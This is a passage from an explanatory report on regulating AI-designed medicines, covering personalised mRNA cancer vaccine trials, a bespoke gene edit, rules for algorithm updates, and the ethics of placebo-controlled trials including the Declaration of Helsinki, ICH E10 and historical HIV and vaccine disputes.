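2. An algorithm ranks the resulting neoantigens by how likely they are to provoke T cells.
3. A factory makes a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA) that encodes the chosen neoantigens, up to 34 of them for intismeran.
4. The factory packs the mRNA into tiny fat particles, which protect it and carry it into the patient's cells. Those cells then produce the neoantigens.

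Patients also take pembrolizumab, an approved immunotherapy that releases a brake on T cells.

The second step is the hardest. The cell has to cut out the fragment and display it on its HLA molecules, which differ from person to person, and a T cell then has to recognise it. *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one algorithm ranks a fragment that binds to HLA above one that doesn't about 91% of the time. Algorithms are much worse at predicting which fragments T cells will recognise. In a small trial of autogene cevumeran, a similar vaccine for pancreatic cancer, only 25 of 230 chosen neoantigens produced a measurable T-cell response.

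A vaccine contains many neoantigens, so it can work even if the algorithm picks many of them badly. If each of 34 neoantigens had an independent 11% chance of provoking T cells, 98% of patients would respond to at least one. But the pancreatic vaccines averaged about 14 neoantigens. The same calculation predicts that 81% of those patients would respond, but only 8 of 16 did. Some patients' immune systems may respond poorly whichever neoantigens the algorithm picks.

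### The two melanoma trials

After a Phase 1 trial, Merck and Moderna tested the vaccine intismeran in KEYNOTE-942 (Phase 2b) and then in INTerpath-001 (Phase 3). In both, two patients got the vaccine with pembrolizumab for every one who got pembrolizumab without it. The Phase 2b figures come from *Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Versus Pembrolizumab Alone in High-Risk Resected Melanoma* (2026), and the Phase 3 figures come from Steinzor's *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (2026). The hazard ratio is the event rate in the vaccine group divided by the event rate in the control group, so 0.5 means half the rate.

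| | KEYNOTE-942 | INTerpath-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 157 | 1,137 |
| Melanoma stages | IIIB–IV | IIB–IV |
| Blinding | none | patients and doctors, with a placebo vaccine |
| Median follow-up | 60 months | 25 months |
| Hazard ratio, recurrence or death (95% range) | 0.51 (0.29–0.89) | 0.58 (0.45–0.75) |
| Hazard ratio, distant spread or death (95% range) | 0.41 (0.20–0.84) | 0.62 (0.45–0.85) |

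After two years in INTerpath-001, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the control group. The vaccine therefore prevented a recurrence or death within two years for about one in eight patients. Severe side effects from treatment were about equally common in the two groups (14.2% and 13.4%).

The groups did equally well for the first six months, with a hazard ratio of 0.99, but after that the ratio was 0.42. The delay makes sense, because patients take nine doses three weeks apart and need time to build up a T-cell response. Nobody knows yet whether the vaccine helps patients live longer. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that seven patients died in each group of KEYNOTE-942. Although the vaccine group was twice as large, fourteen deaths are too few to be sure of a difference.

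The result was weaker than the Phase 2b data had led investors to hope, and Moderna's shares fell 21%. Steinzor reports that analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought approval was likely but asked whether giving immunotherapy before surgery might work as well for less money.

### What the trials validated

The Phase 3 trial gave about 758 people each a different version of the vaccine. It therefore provides far more information about the design method than a trial of an ordinary AI-designed drug, which tests only one molecule the method produced. If none of the 758 had suffered a particular kind of harm, that harm would probably affect fewer than 1 in 250 future patients, even though each would receive a new vaccine.

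The trial measured the average effect of the whole procedure, so it can't show whether a particular patient's vaccine worked or how much the algorithm contributed. The control group got no vaccine, so part of the benefit could come from the mRNA and fat particles stimulating the immune system generally. In KEYNOTE-942, patients on the vaccine developed new families of T cells, which expanded more in patients whose cancer did not return. That supports the intended mechanism, but patients with stronger immune systems might have done better anyway. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, researchers would have to compare its vaccines with ones built from mutations chosen at random or by an older method. Wei and colleagues found little direct evidence of this kind for any vaccine.

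Manufacturing is part of the procedure too. In KEYNOTE-942, each vaccine took about six to eight weeks to make, the factory released 106 of the 107 requested, and 104 patients received theirs. If a patient's cancer returns during the wait, the procedure has failed for that patient. The main INTerpath-001 analysis therefore rightly counted everyone randomly assigned. Leaving out patients who never got a dose of vaccine or placebo as planned lowers the hazard ratio from 0.58 to 0.51. The lower figure is useful to a patient whose vaccine is ready, but it would mislead someone still deciding whether to order one.

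Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened its *Draft guideline on individualised mRNA cancer immunotherapies* for comment in February 2025. Under the draft, a single authorisation could cover every patient's version of such a product. The company would test the fixed parts (the mRNA backbone and the fat particles) once. It would record why it chose each patient's neoantigens, which are the variable part, but would not have to test each version in animals. The MHRA later confirmed in its *Response to consultation feedback on Draft guideline on individualised mRNA cancer immunotherapies* that these products must meet the same standard of clinical evidence as other therapies.

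### A gene edit for one child

Melanoma is common enough for a trial with 1,137 patients. Some genetic diseases have only a few patients in the world with the same mutation, and for those diseases even a trial of the design method has to be tiny.

KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Ammonia comes from digesting protein and damages the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues in Philadelphia designed a base editor for him, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA at a chosen place. A guide RNA leads the editor to that place, and fat particles carry both into the liver.

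The team tested the treatment in cells with KJ's mutation, in mice and in monkeys within about six months. The FDA then took a week to allow its use. KJ got a low first dose in February 2025 and two higher ones that spring. Afterwards he could eat more protein while taking half as much medicine to control his ammonia, and he went home in June. His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they never directly measured how many of his cells the treatment had corrected.

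Nobody else is likely to need this exact drug, but other patients could receive the same editor and particles, with a new guide RNA for each mutation. The Philadelphia team has planned a trial of this approach in children who have one of several related ammonia disorders.

### The plausible-mechanism pathway

In November 2025 Prasad and Makary, then senior officials at the FDA, announced a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments in the New England Journal of Medicine. It has five conditions:

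1. Doctors know the specific molecular abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or something very close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease develops without treatment.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment hit its target, for example that it made the edit.
5. Patients get better, or their disease takes a better course than expected.

Once several patients in a row have done well on different versions, the manufacturer could apply for approval. It would then have to keep monitoring patients for loss of benefit and unintended edits. The FDA followed this with draft guidance in February 2026 that focuses on gene editing and RNA-based drugs for genetic diseases with a known cause.

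The third condition replaces the control group, so the pathway suits diseases that are both severe and predictable. If half of untreated babies die by a certain age, five out of five treated babies would survive to that age by luck only about 3% of the time. If 90% survive without treatment, all five would survive by luck 59% of the time, so their survival would be almost no evidence that the drug works. Treated and untreated babies also have to be compared from the same age. KJ was about six months old when he got his first dose, so he had survived the period when many babies with his disease die. Comparing treated six-month-olds with all untreated newborns would make even a useless drug appear to save lives.

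The fourth condition guards against some of these errors, because a drug that never reached its target can't have caused the improvement. But the condition is hard to meet in practice, as KJ's case shows. When a drug targets the liver, a blood test may detect the corrected protein or a fall in a toxic substance, but doctors can't easily sample the brain.

Most diseases don't meet the first condition. Nobody can name one molecular abnormality that causes Alzheimer's disease, depression or idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat. The pathway requires a known cause, so an AI model's prediction that a protein drives a disease wouldn't be enough. The pathway therefore offers little to a drug like rentosertib.

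### When the algorithm changes

When regulators approve a design procedure, the problem of later models arises within a single product. The MHRA wants companies to keep the design steps fixed during a pivotal trial, so the algorithm is years old by the time the results arrive. The company may by then have a better one ready that the trial did not test.

Repeating the trial for each update is impossible. To compare two versions, the company needs a certain number of recurrences or deaths in a trial with equal groups:

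events = 4 (z_α + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio between the new version and the old one. If the new version cuts the rate of recurrence by a further 15%, HR is 0.85, and the trial needs about 1,590 events for 90% power. Only about one patient in six would have an event within two years, so the trial would have to enroll roughly 9,600 patients, more than eight times as many as INTerpath-001, and the next version would be out before enrollment finished.

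The evidence required for an update should therefore depend on how much of the original evidence still applies. The MHRA has settled only the fourth row of the table, where it would treat the result as a new product. The other rows are one reasonable proposal.

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Faster software that picks the same mutations | rerun both versions on stored tumour data |
| Better ranking of the same kinds of mutation | the same, plus T-cell responses in a small group of patients |
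| A new source of neoantigens, such as proteins that healthy cells also make in small amounts | new safety data in patients, because T cells might attack healthy tissue |
| A new mRNA backbone or new fat particles | tests from the start, as for a new product |
| Use in a different cancer | a new trial that measures recurrence or survival |

For the second row, a company could test two versions of the algorithm in the same patient. It would fill half of the vaccine's 34 places with the old version's picks and half with the new one's, then count how many from each half provoked T cells. If 11% of the old picks and 20% of the new ones provoke T cells, the company needs about 334 picks from each version for 90% power, which is 20 patients. In practice it would need somewhat more, because responses within one patient are correlated. A T-cell response is only a surrogate endpoint, so the company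 would have to show in earlier trials that stronger responses go with fewer recurrences.

The MHRA wants companies to record, after approval, which version of the algorithm chose the neoantigens for each batch, so that they can compare how patients fared with each version. This is worth doing, but general care also improves over time, so the comparison would be fairer if the company randomly assigned patients to the old or new version for a while.

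### Change plans for AI medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices face the same problem, and the FDA lets them seek permission for changes in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will retrain and test the software, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024.

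Several groups that responded to the MHRA's draft asked for the same approach. Some suggested that low-risk changes could go ahead automatically while the agency reviewed the riskier ones. The MHRA replied that it would look at what other countries do. It also supports applying drug manufacturing rules, instead of medical device rules, to algorithms that design products. Its draft does not allow algorithms that keep learning while in use.

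Change plans work well for devices because companies can often test an update on old cases with known answers. The makers of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans, for example, can run a new version on 10,000 stored scans and count its mistakes. A new algorithm for choosing cancer vaccine targets can also be run on stored tumours, but the patients were never vaccinated against the targets it picks, so nobody knows whether that would have kept the cancer away. A change plan for a cancer vaccine would therefore need a validated substitute for that outcome, such as T-cell responses, or it would cover only small changes.

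With that limit, the approach could carry over to drugs. Companies already agree with the FDA on plans for manufacturing changes, and altering a few of 34 neoantigens is arguably a smaller change than updating a flu vaccine for a new strain. A plan could also specify which results would stop an update, such as fewer T-cell responses than the old version produced.

### How far the idea extends

The approach works best when variants share a platform, a manufacturing process and a mechanism of action, because test results carry over only for the parts that stay the same.

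| Treatment | What stays the same | What a new version can change |
|---|---|---|
| Intismeran | mRNA backbone, particles, way of acting | which proteins T cells attack |
| Base editor for liver diseases | editor, particles | where it edits, including by mistake |
| New antibody | general structure, manufacturing | the target and everything that follows from hitting it |
| New small molecule | almost nothing | absorption, breakdown, targets, toxicity |

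An antibody can be dangerous even if it is made by the same process as safe ones. TGN1412 put six volunteers in intensive care because of its effect on T cells, although many earlier antibodies had been safe. Products built on the same platform can also share the same risks. In June 2025 the FDA granted a platform designation, which lets a company reuse data in later applications, to the virus that Sarepta Therapeutics uses to deliver its gene therapies. The FDA revoked the designation in July, after three patients who had received products based on that virus died of liver failure.

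Even among mRNA cancer vaccines, results for one vaccine or cancer may not apply to another. *Sequence-Anchored Shared Tumor-Specific Epitopes for Pre-Manufactured HLA-Matched mRNA Cancer Vaccine Libraries* warns that the KEYNOTE-942 results don't show that ready-made vaccines with the same neoantigens for many patients will work. Merck and Moderna are running new trials of intismeran in other cancers, including three Phase 3 trials in lung cancer.

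For ordinary small molecules, a tiny change in structure can make a large difference. The allergy pill terfenadine occasionally caused fatal heart rhythms when the liver couldn't break it down. The body normally converts it into fexofenadine, which differs by one small chemical group and doesn't have this effect. Terfenadine left the market in the 1990s, while fexofenadine is still a common allergy pill. A design model that produced both would have used the same procedure for each, so approving the procedure would have approved both drugs.

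A design model's record should count for something. If its first 20 molecules were all safe, the 21st deserves more trust than a molecule from an unknown source. But 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a 14% chance that the next molecule is dangerous. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% would take 299 safe molecules in a row, more than any company will test in people for many years. The old record also might not apply to new versions of the model.

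Whether it makes sense to approve a method also depends on how many people take each version. A bad version of intismeran fails one patient, so it is right to judge the average result across patients. A small molecule might go to 100,000 people, and if it damages their livers, good average results for the same model's other molecules don't help them. A drug with that many potential patients can also have its own trial, unlike a vaccine made for one person.

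The case for approving a method is stronger when the drugs it produces differ in a narrow, well-understood way. Antisense drugs, short strands of modified genetic material that change how cells read a gene, often share their chemistry and differ mainly in sequence. A company with a long record in one such chemistry could reasonably ask to do fewer animal tests and start at a higher first dose. Regulators would have to define strictly what counts as the same "procedure", because companies would gain from making it cover as many molecules as possible. The MHRA draws this kind of line when it treats new fat particles as a new product.

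## When a placebo group is unethical

A small molecule that may go to 100,000 people needs its own trial, and the trial needs a control group. If nothing works against the disease, researchers can give that group a placebo without depriving anyone of treatment. Once a good drug exists, a placebo can leave patients worse off than if they had never joined the trial, and some ethicists conclude that placebo groups are then unethical. If they are right, researchers can't use the clearest way to prove that an AI-designed drug works when the disease already has a good drug.

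### The argument and its premises

The case against placebo has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An effective treatment for the disease exists.
2. Participants who get a placebo instead suffer harm that the treatment would have prevented.
3. Researchers may not let participants suffer avoidable harm for the sake of knowledge.
4. Therefore, researchers may not use a placebo group.

For some diseases, a placebo group is clearly unethical. Bacterial meningitis kills most untreated patients, often within days, and most patients given antibiotics survive, so no ethics committee would let a company test a new antibiotic for meningitis against a placebo.

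In other diseases one of the premises fails. A treatment that works on average may do nothing for a particular patient, or cause side effects the patient can't bear. The second premise fails if patients take the placebo on top of the existing treatment, and the harm may be trivial if the disease is mild and the trial short. The third premise is too strong. Healthy volunteers in Phase 1 trials accept the risk of side effects purely for the sake of knowledge, and researchers take blood samples that patients don't need for their care. Most people find this acceptable if the risks are modest and the volunteers understand them. A more defensible premise would forbid only serious harm, and the conclusion would then apply only to trials in which going without treatment is seriously harmful.

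### The Declaration of Helsinki and ICH E10

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's code of ethics for research on people, adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. Under paragraph 33, researchers must normally test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists. If one does exist, they may use a placebo only if they have compelling scientific reasons for needing it to find out whether the new treatment works or is safe, and if the people on placebo will not face "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" from missing the proven treatment.

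The World Medical Association has both tightened and loosened its rule on placebo groups. According to its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision called for limiting placebo trials to cases where no proven treatment exists. Huitfeldt (2001), a statistician, predicted that companies would therefore have to rely more on non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. In 2002 the association added a note that allowed a placebo for scientific reasons or in minor conditions, and in 2008 it began to require both a scientific reason and the absence of serious risk. RedBioética UNESCO (2024), a Latin American bioethics network, believes the 2008 and 2013 versions loosened the protection of participants. Those versions were looser than the 2000 text but stricter than the 2002 note.

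Drug regulators use a separate guideline, ICH E10, which they agreed with the drug industries of the European Union, Japan and the United States in 2000. FDA published it as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). Under E10, a placebo is generally inappropriate if an available treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible damage in the patients being studied. One exception is a treatment so toxic that many patients refuse it. If no serious harm is at stake, researchers may ask patients to join a placebo trial even if they will be uncomfortable, provided nobody pressures them and they know about the alternatives. In E10's example, a short placebo trial in patients with mild high blood pressure and no organ damage might be acceptable, but a longer trial or one in sicker patients probably would not be.

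The main difference is that E10 does not require a compelling scientific reason for using a placebo. Under E10, a company could run a placebo trial of a new hay fever pill just because it was cheaper, but the Declaration of Helsinki would not allow this. In 2008 the FDA stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration and asked for "good clinical practice" instead, so a company seeking American approval mainly has to meet the looser standard. Many ethics committees still apply the Declaration, though.

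E10 also describes a case in which neither kind of control group works. Clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack, so a placebo group would be unethical. But hospitals now also reopen arteries mechanically, and nobody knows how much the older drugs add to that. A new drug that matched an older one might therefore add nothing, and E10 concludes that new clot-dissolving drugs may be very difficult to study.

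### Three positions on placebo

In a 1994 article, *The Continuing Unethical Use of Placebo Controls*, the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Karin Michels argued that every patient in a trial, including those in the control group, is entitled to the best proven treatment, and that neither a patient's consent nor a regulator's wish for clean data changes this. They also pointed out that doctors usually want to know whether a new drug is better than the old one, which a placebo trial doesn't show.

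Robert Temple and Susan Ellenberg, who both worked at the FDA, replied in 2000 that placebo trials can be ethical even where effective treatment exists, as long as delaying that treatment causes no serious or lasting harm and patients know their alternatives. Their main reason was scientific. In diseases such as depression, proven drugs often fail to beat placebo in a given trial, so if a new drug matches an old one, it may be that neither worked. Such a trial exposes people to a new drug without showing whether it works, which is also an ethical problem.

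In 2001 Ezekiel Emanuel and Franklin Miller of the US National Institutes of Health proposed a middle ground. When a proven treatment exists, they would allow a placebo only for a good scientific reason, such as a high rate of improvement on placebo, a disease that comes and goes, or an existing drug that works only partly. Patients on placebo must also be not much more likely than treated patients to die, become disabled, or suffer severe discomfort or serious harm, even temporary harm. The table applies each position to three trials in which a placebo would replace a proven drug.

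| Disease | Rothman and Michels | Emanuel and Miller | Temple and Ellenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever, for two weeks | no | yes, with a good scientific reason | yes |
| Vomiting caused by chemotherapy | no | no | probably |
| Bacterial meningitis | no | no | no |

The second row is the best argument for the middle position. Violent vomiting usually leaves no lasting damage, but few people would accept letting cancer patients go through it when a drug could prevent it. The first row is the best argument against the strict position. The ban does not seem to protect an adult who understands that the trial means two weeks of sneezing and wants to help.

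Trial data can partly show how much harm a placebo does. Khan and colleagues (2000) counted suicides among 19,639 patients in antidepressant trials submitted to the FDA. The yearly rate was 0.4% on placebo, 0.7% on older antidepressants and 0.8% on the new drugs, differences that could be due to chance. These results are reassuring about short, closely supervised trials, but such trials usually exclude suicidal patients, so the results don't show that a placebo would be safe for them.

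### Equipoise

Doctors have a duty to give each patient the treatment they think best. A doctor who believes the new drug is better therefore seems to wrong any patient randomly assigned to the control group. An early answer was that doctors may enrol patients only if they are perfectly undecided about which treatment is better. Few doctors are, and one who starts out undecided might lean one way after a few patients do well.

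In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a better test, clinical equipoise, which means real disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. One doctor's confidence does not create or remove equipoise. A doctor who prefers one treatment may therefore still offer a trial, because equally competent colleagues prefer the other and the doctor may be wrong. Freedman also required that the trial be able to settle the disagreement.

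Equipoise has to hold between all the treatments patients in the trial might get. Experts may disagree about whether a new epilepsy drug is better than the standard one, which makes a direct comparison ethical. But a placebo group would give some patients a treatment that experts agree is worse than the standard drug. Freedman's test therefore supports Rothman and Michels in such cases.

Miller and another bioethicist, Howard Brody, objected in 2003 that the equipoise test treats research as if it were medical care. They argued that doctors treat patients for their own good, while researchers study volunteers to help other people and owe those volunteers honesty and a limit on the risks. Their view seems right for mild conditions. For serious ones the disagreement matters less, because a sensible limit on risk would rule out the same placebo groups as equipoise.

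### Whether a confident AI forecast removes equipoise

Suppose a fatal disease has no treatment, and before the pivotal trial of a new drug, an AI model predicts a 95% chance of success. It may seem wrong to give half of the patients a placebo.

The argument that equipoise is gone is that experts disagree because the evidence is incomplete, and those who knew a model had been right about hundreds of similar drugs would have little left to disagree about. Early results have had this effect before. In a Phase 1 trial of the melanoma drug vemurafenib, tumours shrank in 26 of 32 patients who had the mutation it targets and took the full dose. The company still ran a trial of 675 patients against an older chemotherapy that rarely worked. After six months, 84% of patients on vemurafenib were alive, compared with 64% on chemotherapy. Critics had argued during the trial that doctors already knew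 enough to give everyone the new drug, and for those patients the critics were right.

But the evidence for vemurafenib came from patients, and no AI model yet has a record that would persuade most experts without patient data. BioinvestGPT, whose published forecasts are among the best documented, had been right about six of seven drugs. Even the hypothetical model from the earlier calculation, which identified 80% of good drugs and 80% of bad ones, would select 44 drugs that succeed and nine that fail out of 100 entering Phase 3, so about one in six of its selections would fail. Until a model's record is much longer, its forecast should be given the same weight as one doctor's strong opinion.

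A drug can also be worse than a placebo. Bexotegrast, a drug for lung scarring, had results much like rentosertib's at the same stage. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial, patients on the top dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on placebo lost some. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, then began a larger trial, BEACON-IPF, but stopped it in 2025 because more patients on the drug than on placebo had complications of their lung disease. A forecast that covers only the main endpoint leaves out this possibility.

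The forecast is least convincing when it comes from the company that wants to sell the drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it uses its own tool, inClinico, to predict and improve the results of rentosertib's trials, but it still chose a placebo-controlled design for Phase 3. Omitting the control group would spare some patients a year on placebo, but if the forecast were wrong, later patients would go on taking a useless drug and probably nobody would find out.

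A good forecast could still reduce the number of people on placebo. A company that expects success could assign two patients to the drug for each one on placebo, check the results early, and move patients who get worse onto active treatment. These changes would do little harm if the forecast were wrong, because the company could still detect the mistake by comparing results with the control group.

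### HIV drugs in pregnancy

A fierce dispute about placebos concerned babies at risk of HIV. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine cut the share of babies infected by their mothers from 25.5% to 8.3%. Women took it for weeks during pregnancy and got it through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks after birth. The course cost about $800, far beyond the health budgets of the countries where most infected women lived.

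Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, often against placebo. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 15 trials in poorer countries in which some or all of the women got no HIV drugs. In 1997 they called the trials unethical, arguing that researchers already knew how to prevent the infections and that no ethics committee would have allowed the same trials in the United States. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defended the trials. They argued that the placebo took nothing away from women who would otherwise have had no treatment. They also said that the long course was not feasible in clinics without drips, and that a comparison with placebo would show soonest whether the short course was worth paying for.

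The results of the Thai trial came in February 1998. Of about 390 babies, 18 whose mothers took the short course were infected, compared with 37 whose mothers took a placebo. Health authorities had an affordable treatment that halved the risk, and researchers stopped giving placebos in similar trials elsewhere. Roughly half a million babies were being infected each year, so getting the answer a year sooner could prevent far more infections than the trial allowed by giving some mothers a placebo.

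A second Thai trial shows that a placebo group was not the only option. It compared longer and shorter courses of zidovudine in 1,437 women, all of whom got the drug. Among babies whose mothers got the shortest course, 10.5% were infected, compared with 4.1% for the longest, and the researchers dropped the shortest course early. But the trial needed more than three times as many women as the placebo trial, and its results were available about two years later.

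Both sides were partly right. The placebo trial was faster, as its defenders said, but the women lacked treatment because of its price, and the researchers' sponsors could have paid for it. If trials must provide a proven treatment only where people can already afford it, companies can run trials on poor patients that they may not run on rich ones. Unless "proven" means proven under local conditions, the trials would be hard to justify under the 2024 Declaration, because HIV infection is serious and irreversible.

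### Placebo trials of vaccines

In spring 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that all new vaccines would have to pass placebo-controlled safety trials before approval. Supporters argued that comparing a new vaccine with an old one can hide side effects that the two share. This is a sound point, and E10 also says that placebo trials are best able to separate a drug's side effects from other illness. Opponents replied that children given a placebo would be unprotected against diseases that existing vaccines prevent.

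Whether the opponents are right depends on the vaccine. If a disease has no vaccine, a placebo deprives nobody of one, and companies have long tested first vaccines this way. The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine gave hundreds of thousands of American children either the vaccine or an inactive injection. But neither Helsinki nor E10 would allow a placebo trial of a new measles vaccine. If 5,000 children got a placebo instead of the existing vaccine and 1% of them caught measles, about 50 would fall ill. Roughly ten of those would go to hospital, at the CDC's estimate of one in five for unvaccinated people.

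Yearly Covid boosters are an intermediate case. In May 2025 Prasad and Makary, then at the FDA, asked for placebo trials before approving new boosters for healthy people under 65. Most of these people had some immunity from earlier infections or vaccinations, their risk of severe illness was low, and rich countries disagreed about whether to offer them boosters. That disagreement is close to what Freedman meant by equipoise. A placebo trial in healthy 55-year-olds is therefore easier to defend than one in people over 75, even though an approved vaccine exists for both.

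Researchers can also measure a vaccine's side effects without leaving anyone unprotected. In the 1980s, Finnish researchers gave each child in 581 pairs of twins both the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and a placebo, three weeks apart. One twin in each pair got the vaccine first and the other got the placebo first, so every child ended up vaccinated. Most of the fevers and other complaints were unrelated to the vaccine, which caused each type of reaction in only 0.5% to 4% of children. This design can detect only reactions that appear within weeks.

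The old argument about trials in poor countries resumed in December 2025, when the CDC agreed to fund a Danish-led study of 14,000 newborns in Guinea-Bissau. Half would get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and half would get their first dose at six weeks, under the national schedule. The researchers pointed out that no child would get less than usual. Critics replied that the World Health Organization recommends a dose within 24 hours, that almost one adult in five in the country carries the virus, and that about 90% of babies infected at birth stay infected for life. Guinea-Bissau's government suspended the study in January 2026. The critics had the stronger case, because the birth dose was already known to protect against hepatitis B. The study was meant to look for the vaccine's other effects on health, which might have justified it if waiting had not put infants at risk of a lasting infection.

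### Designs that limit the harm

In serious diseases, the most common solution is an add-on trial, in which everyone keeps the standard treatment and takes either the new drug or a placebo as well. Researchers often test drugs for cancer, epilepsy and heart failure this way. The standard treatment must leave room for improvement, as it nearly always does. E10 adds that the design tends to succeed only if the two drugs act in different ways, and that it shows the value of the combination rather than of the new drug alone.

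The new drug and the standard treatment can also interfere with each other. The FIBRONEER-IPF trial of nerandomilast let patients with lung scarring stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs. Pirfenidone lowers the amount of nerandomilast in the blood, and among patients taking it, only the higher dose helped. A trial without background treatment would not have revealed this.

If patients stay off other treatment, the trial can have a rescue rule. For example, anyone in the placebo group whose blood pressure passes a set level switches immediately to an active drug, and the need for rescue counts as an outcome. Patients then spend little time without adequate treatment, but the trial mostly shows short-term effects. Takeda's psoriasis trials instead limited the placebo period to 16 weeks, although several good psoriasis drugs were on the market. Itchy skin patches are unpleasant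 over that time but rarely do permanent damage, so these trials fall well within E10.

A short placebo period is harder to justify if the disease does permanent damage. HCPLive (2026) reports on a 26-week trial of deupirfenidone, a modified form of pirfenidone, in patients with lung scarring. The trial also had pirfenidone and placebo groups, and it borrowed data from older trials. Patients lost about 113 millilitres of lung capacity on placebo and about 52 on pirfenidone. Those on the higher dose of deupirfenidone lost 91 millilitres less than those on placebo. After half a year, the average patient on placebo had therefore lost about 60 millilitres more than the average patient on pirfenidone, which was already on the market. Normal ageing takes roughly two years to cause that much loss.

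Another design gives everyone the new drug first. Patients who do well are then randomly assigned to stay on it or switch to placebo, and researchers count relapses. Those who switch stay on placebo only until symptoms return. But the trial randomizes only people who responded to the drug and tolerated it, so it overstates the benefit for patients in general. Stopping some drugs suddenly can also cause a relapse that looks like proof that the drug was working.

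Finally, a trial can enrol patients whom the existing drugs have failed or who can't tolerate them. A placebo doesn't deprive these patients of a treatment they could use, though a drug that works for them may work differently in others. Researchers have to check why each patient is off treatment. One lung-fibrosis trial listed by UI Health Care, the University of Iowa's hospital system, excludes newly diagnosed patients who need standard treatment and would forgo it just to take part. If patients are untreated because they can't afford the drug, the trial raises the same objection as the HIV trials did.

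### Rentosertib's control group

Patients with lung scarring can suffer irreversible harm if they receive only a placebo. Nintedanib and pirfenidone each slow the loss of lung capacity by very roughly half, and the FDA approved nerandomilast as a third option in October 2025. When Insilico Medicine announced rentosertib's placebo-controlled Phase 3 trial in July 2026, it did not say whether patients may keep taking their existing drugs.

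The Phase 3 trial may let patients keep taking their standard medication, since *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients in the Phase 2a trial did so alongside rentosertib or placebo. If it does, it is an add-on trial for those patients and raises no special ethical problem. If it required patients to go a year without a drug that was helping them, it would violate both the Declaration of Helsinki and ICH E10. If it enrolled only people who had tried the standard drugs or freely refused them, a placebo would be defensible, provided the patients could start treatment when they got worse.

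An add-on design would probably not hide a real benefit. In FIBRONEER-IPF, more than three quarters of patients were taking an existing drug, and the placebo group still lost lung capacity. The table gives the average change over a year, as reported by AJMC (2025).

| Existing treatment | Nerandomilast, higher dose | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −79.2 ml | −148.7 ml | 69.5 ml |
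| Nintedanib | −118.5 ml | −191.6 ml | 73.1 ml |

Nerandomilast reduced the loss of lung capacity by about as much in patients on nintedanib as in those on no other drug. These differences are also close to the 72 millilitres that rentosertib's trial can detect with 90% power under the earlier assumptions. Patients on nintedanib lost more lung capacity than those on no other drug, but doctors may have prescribed it to patients whose disease was advancing faster. Because nintedanib was not assigned at random, the table cannot show whether it does harm.

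Some trials limit how many patients can take background treatment instead of banning it. *Bexotegrast for Treatment of Idiopathic Pulmonary fibrosis* (Wuyts, 2026) describes the plan for BEACON-IPF, which allowed nintedanib or pirfenidone in at most 70% of patients. A limit like this guarantees enough patients without background treatment to show how the new drug works alone. The trial may also have to turn away patients on standard treatment, which is fair only if nobody encourages them to stop treatment to get in.

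Keeping the control group may also become harder during the trial. Bristol Myers Squibb announced in October 2026 that admilparant, a pill with a new mechanism, had slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 3 trial of about 1,255 patients (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). The lower dose beat placebo, but the higher one did not reach statistical significance, and the company has not yet published the size of the effect. Rentosertib's main results are not due until October 2029. If regulators approve admilparant before then, Insilico should tell its patients and let them take it. If more patients on placebo than on rentosertib take it, the two groups' results will look more alike, and the trial may underestimate rentosertib's effect.

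### Stopping early for benefit

A trial can spare patients time on placebo by stopping once the drug is clearly better. An independent committee looks at the results while the company and the doctors stay blinded. Under one common rule, the committee checks once, halfway through, and the trial stops only if the drug is ahead by at least 2.80 standard errors. The threshold at the end is 1.98 instead of the usual 1.96, so the early check barely reduces the trial's power.

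Stopping a placebo-controlled trial early makes sense if the treatment's benefit is large and the harm of waiting is grave. The 1994 zidovudine trial stopped at its first interim check, when 13 babies in the treated group and 40 in the placebo group were infected with HIV. Continuing would have led to more infected babies and only a slightly more precise estimate of the drug's benefit.

Stopping a trial early because the drug seems to work tends to exaggerate the drug's effect. In the earlier lung example with 84 patients per group, 42 per group would have results at the halfway check, and the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 44 millilitres. The trial could stop only if the drug seemed to save at least 122 millilitres. If the drug really saved 100, that would happen about 31% of the time, and the estimated saving in the trials that stopped would average 150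 millilitres. If it really saved 50, the trial would stop only 5% of the time, but the estimate would then average about 140. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 similar trials that hadn't, and found much larger estimated benefits in the trials that stopped, especially the small ones.

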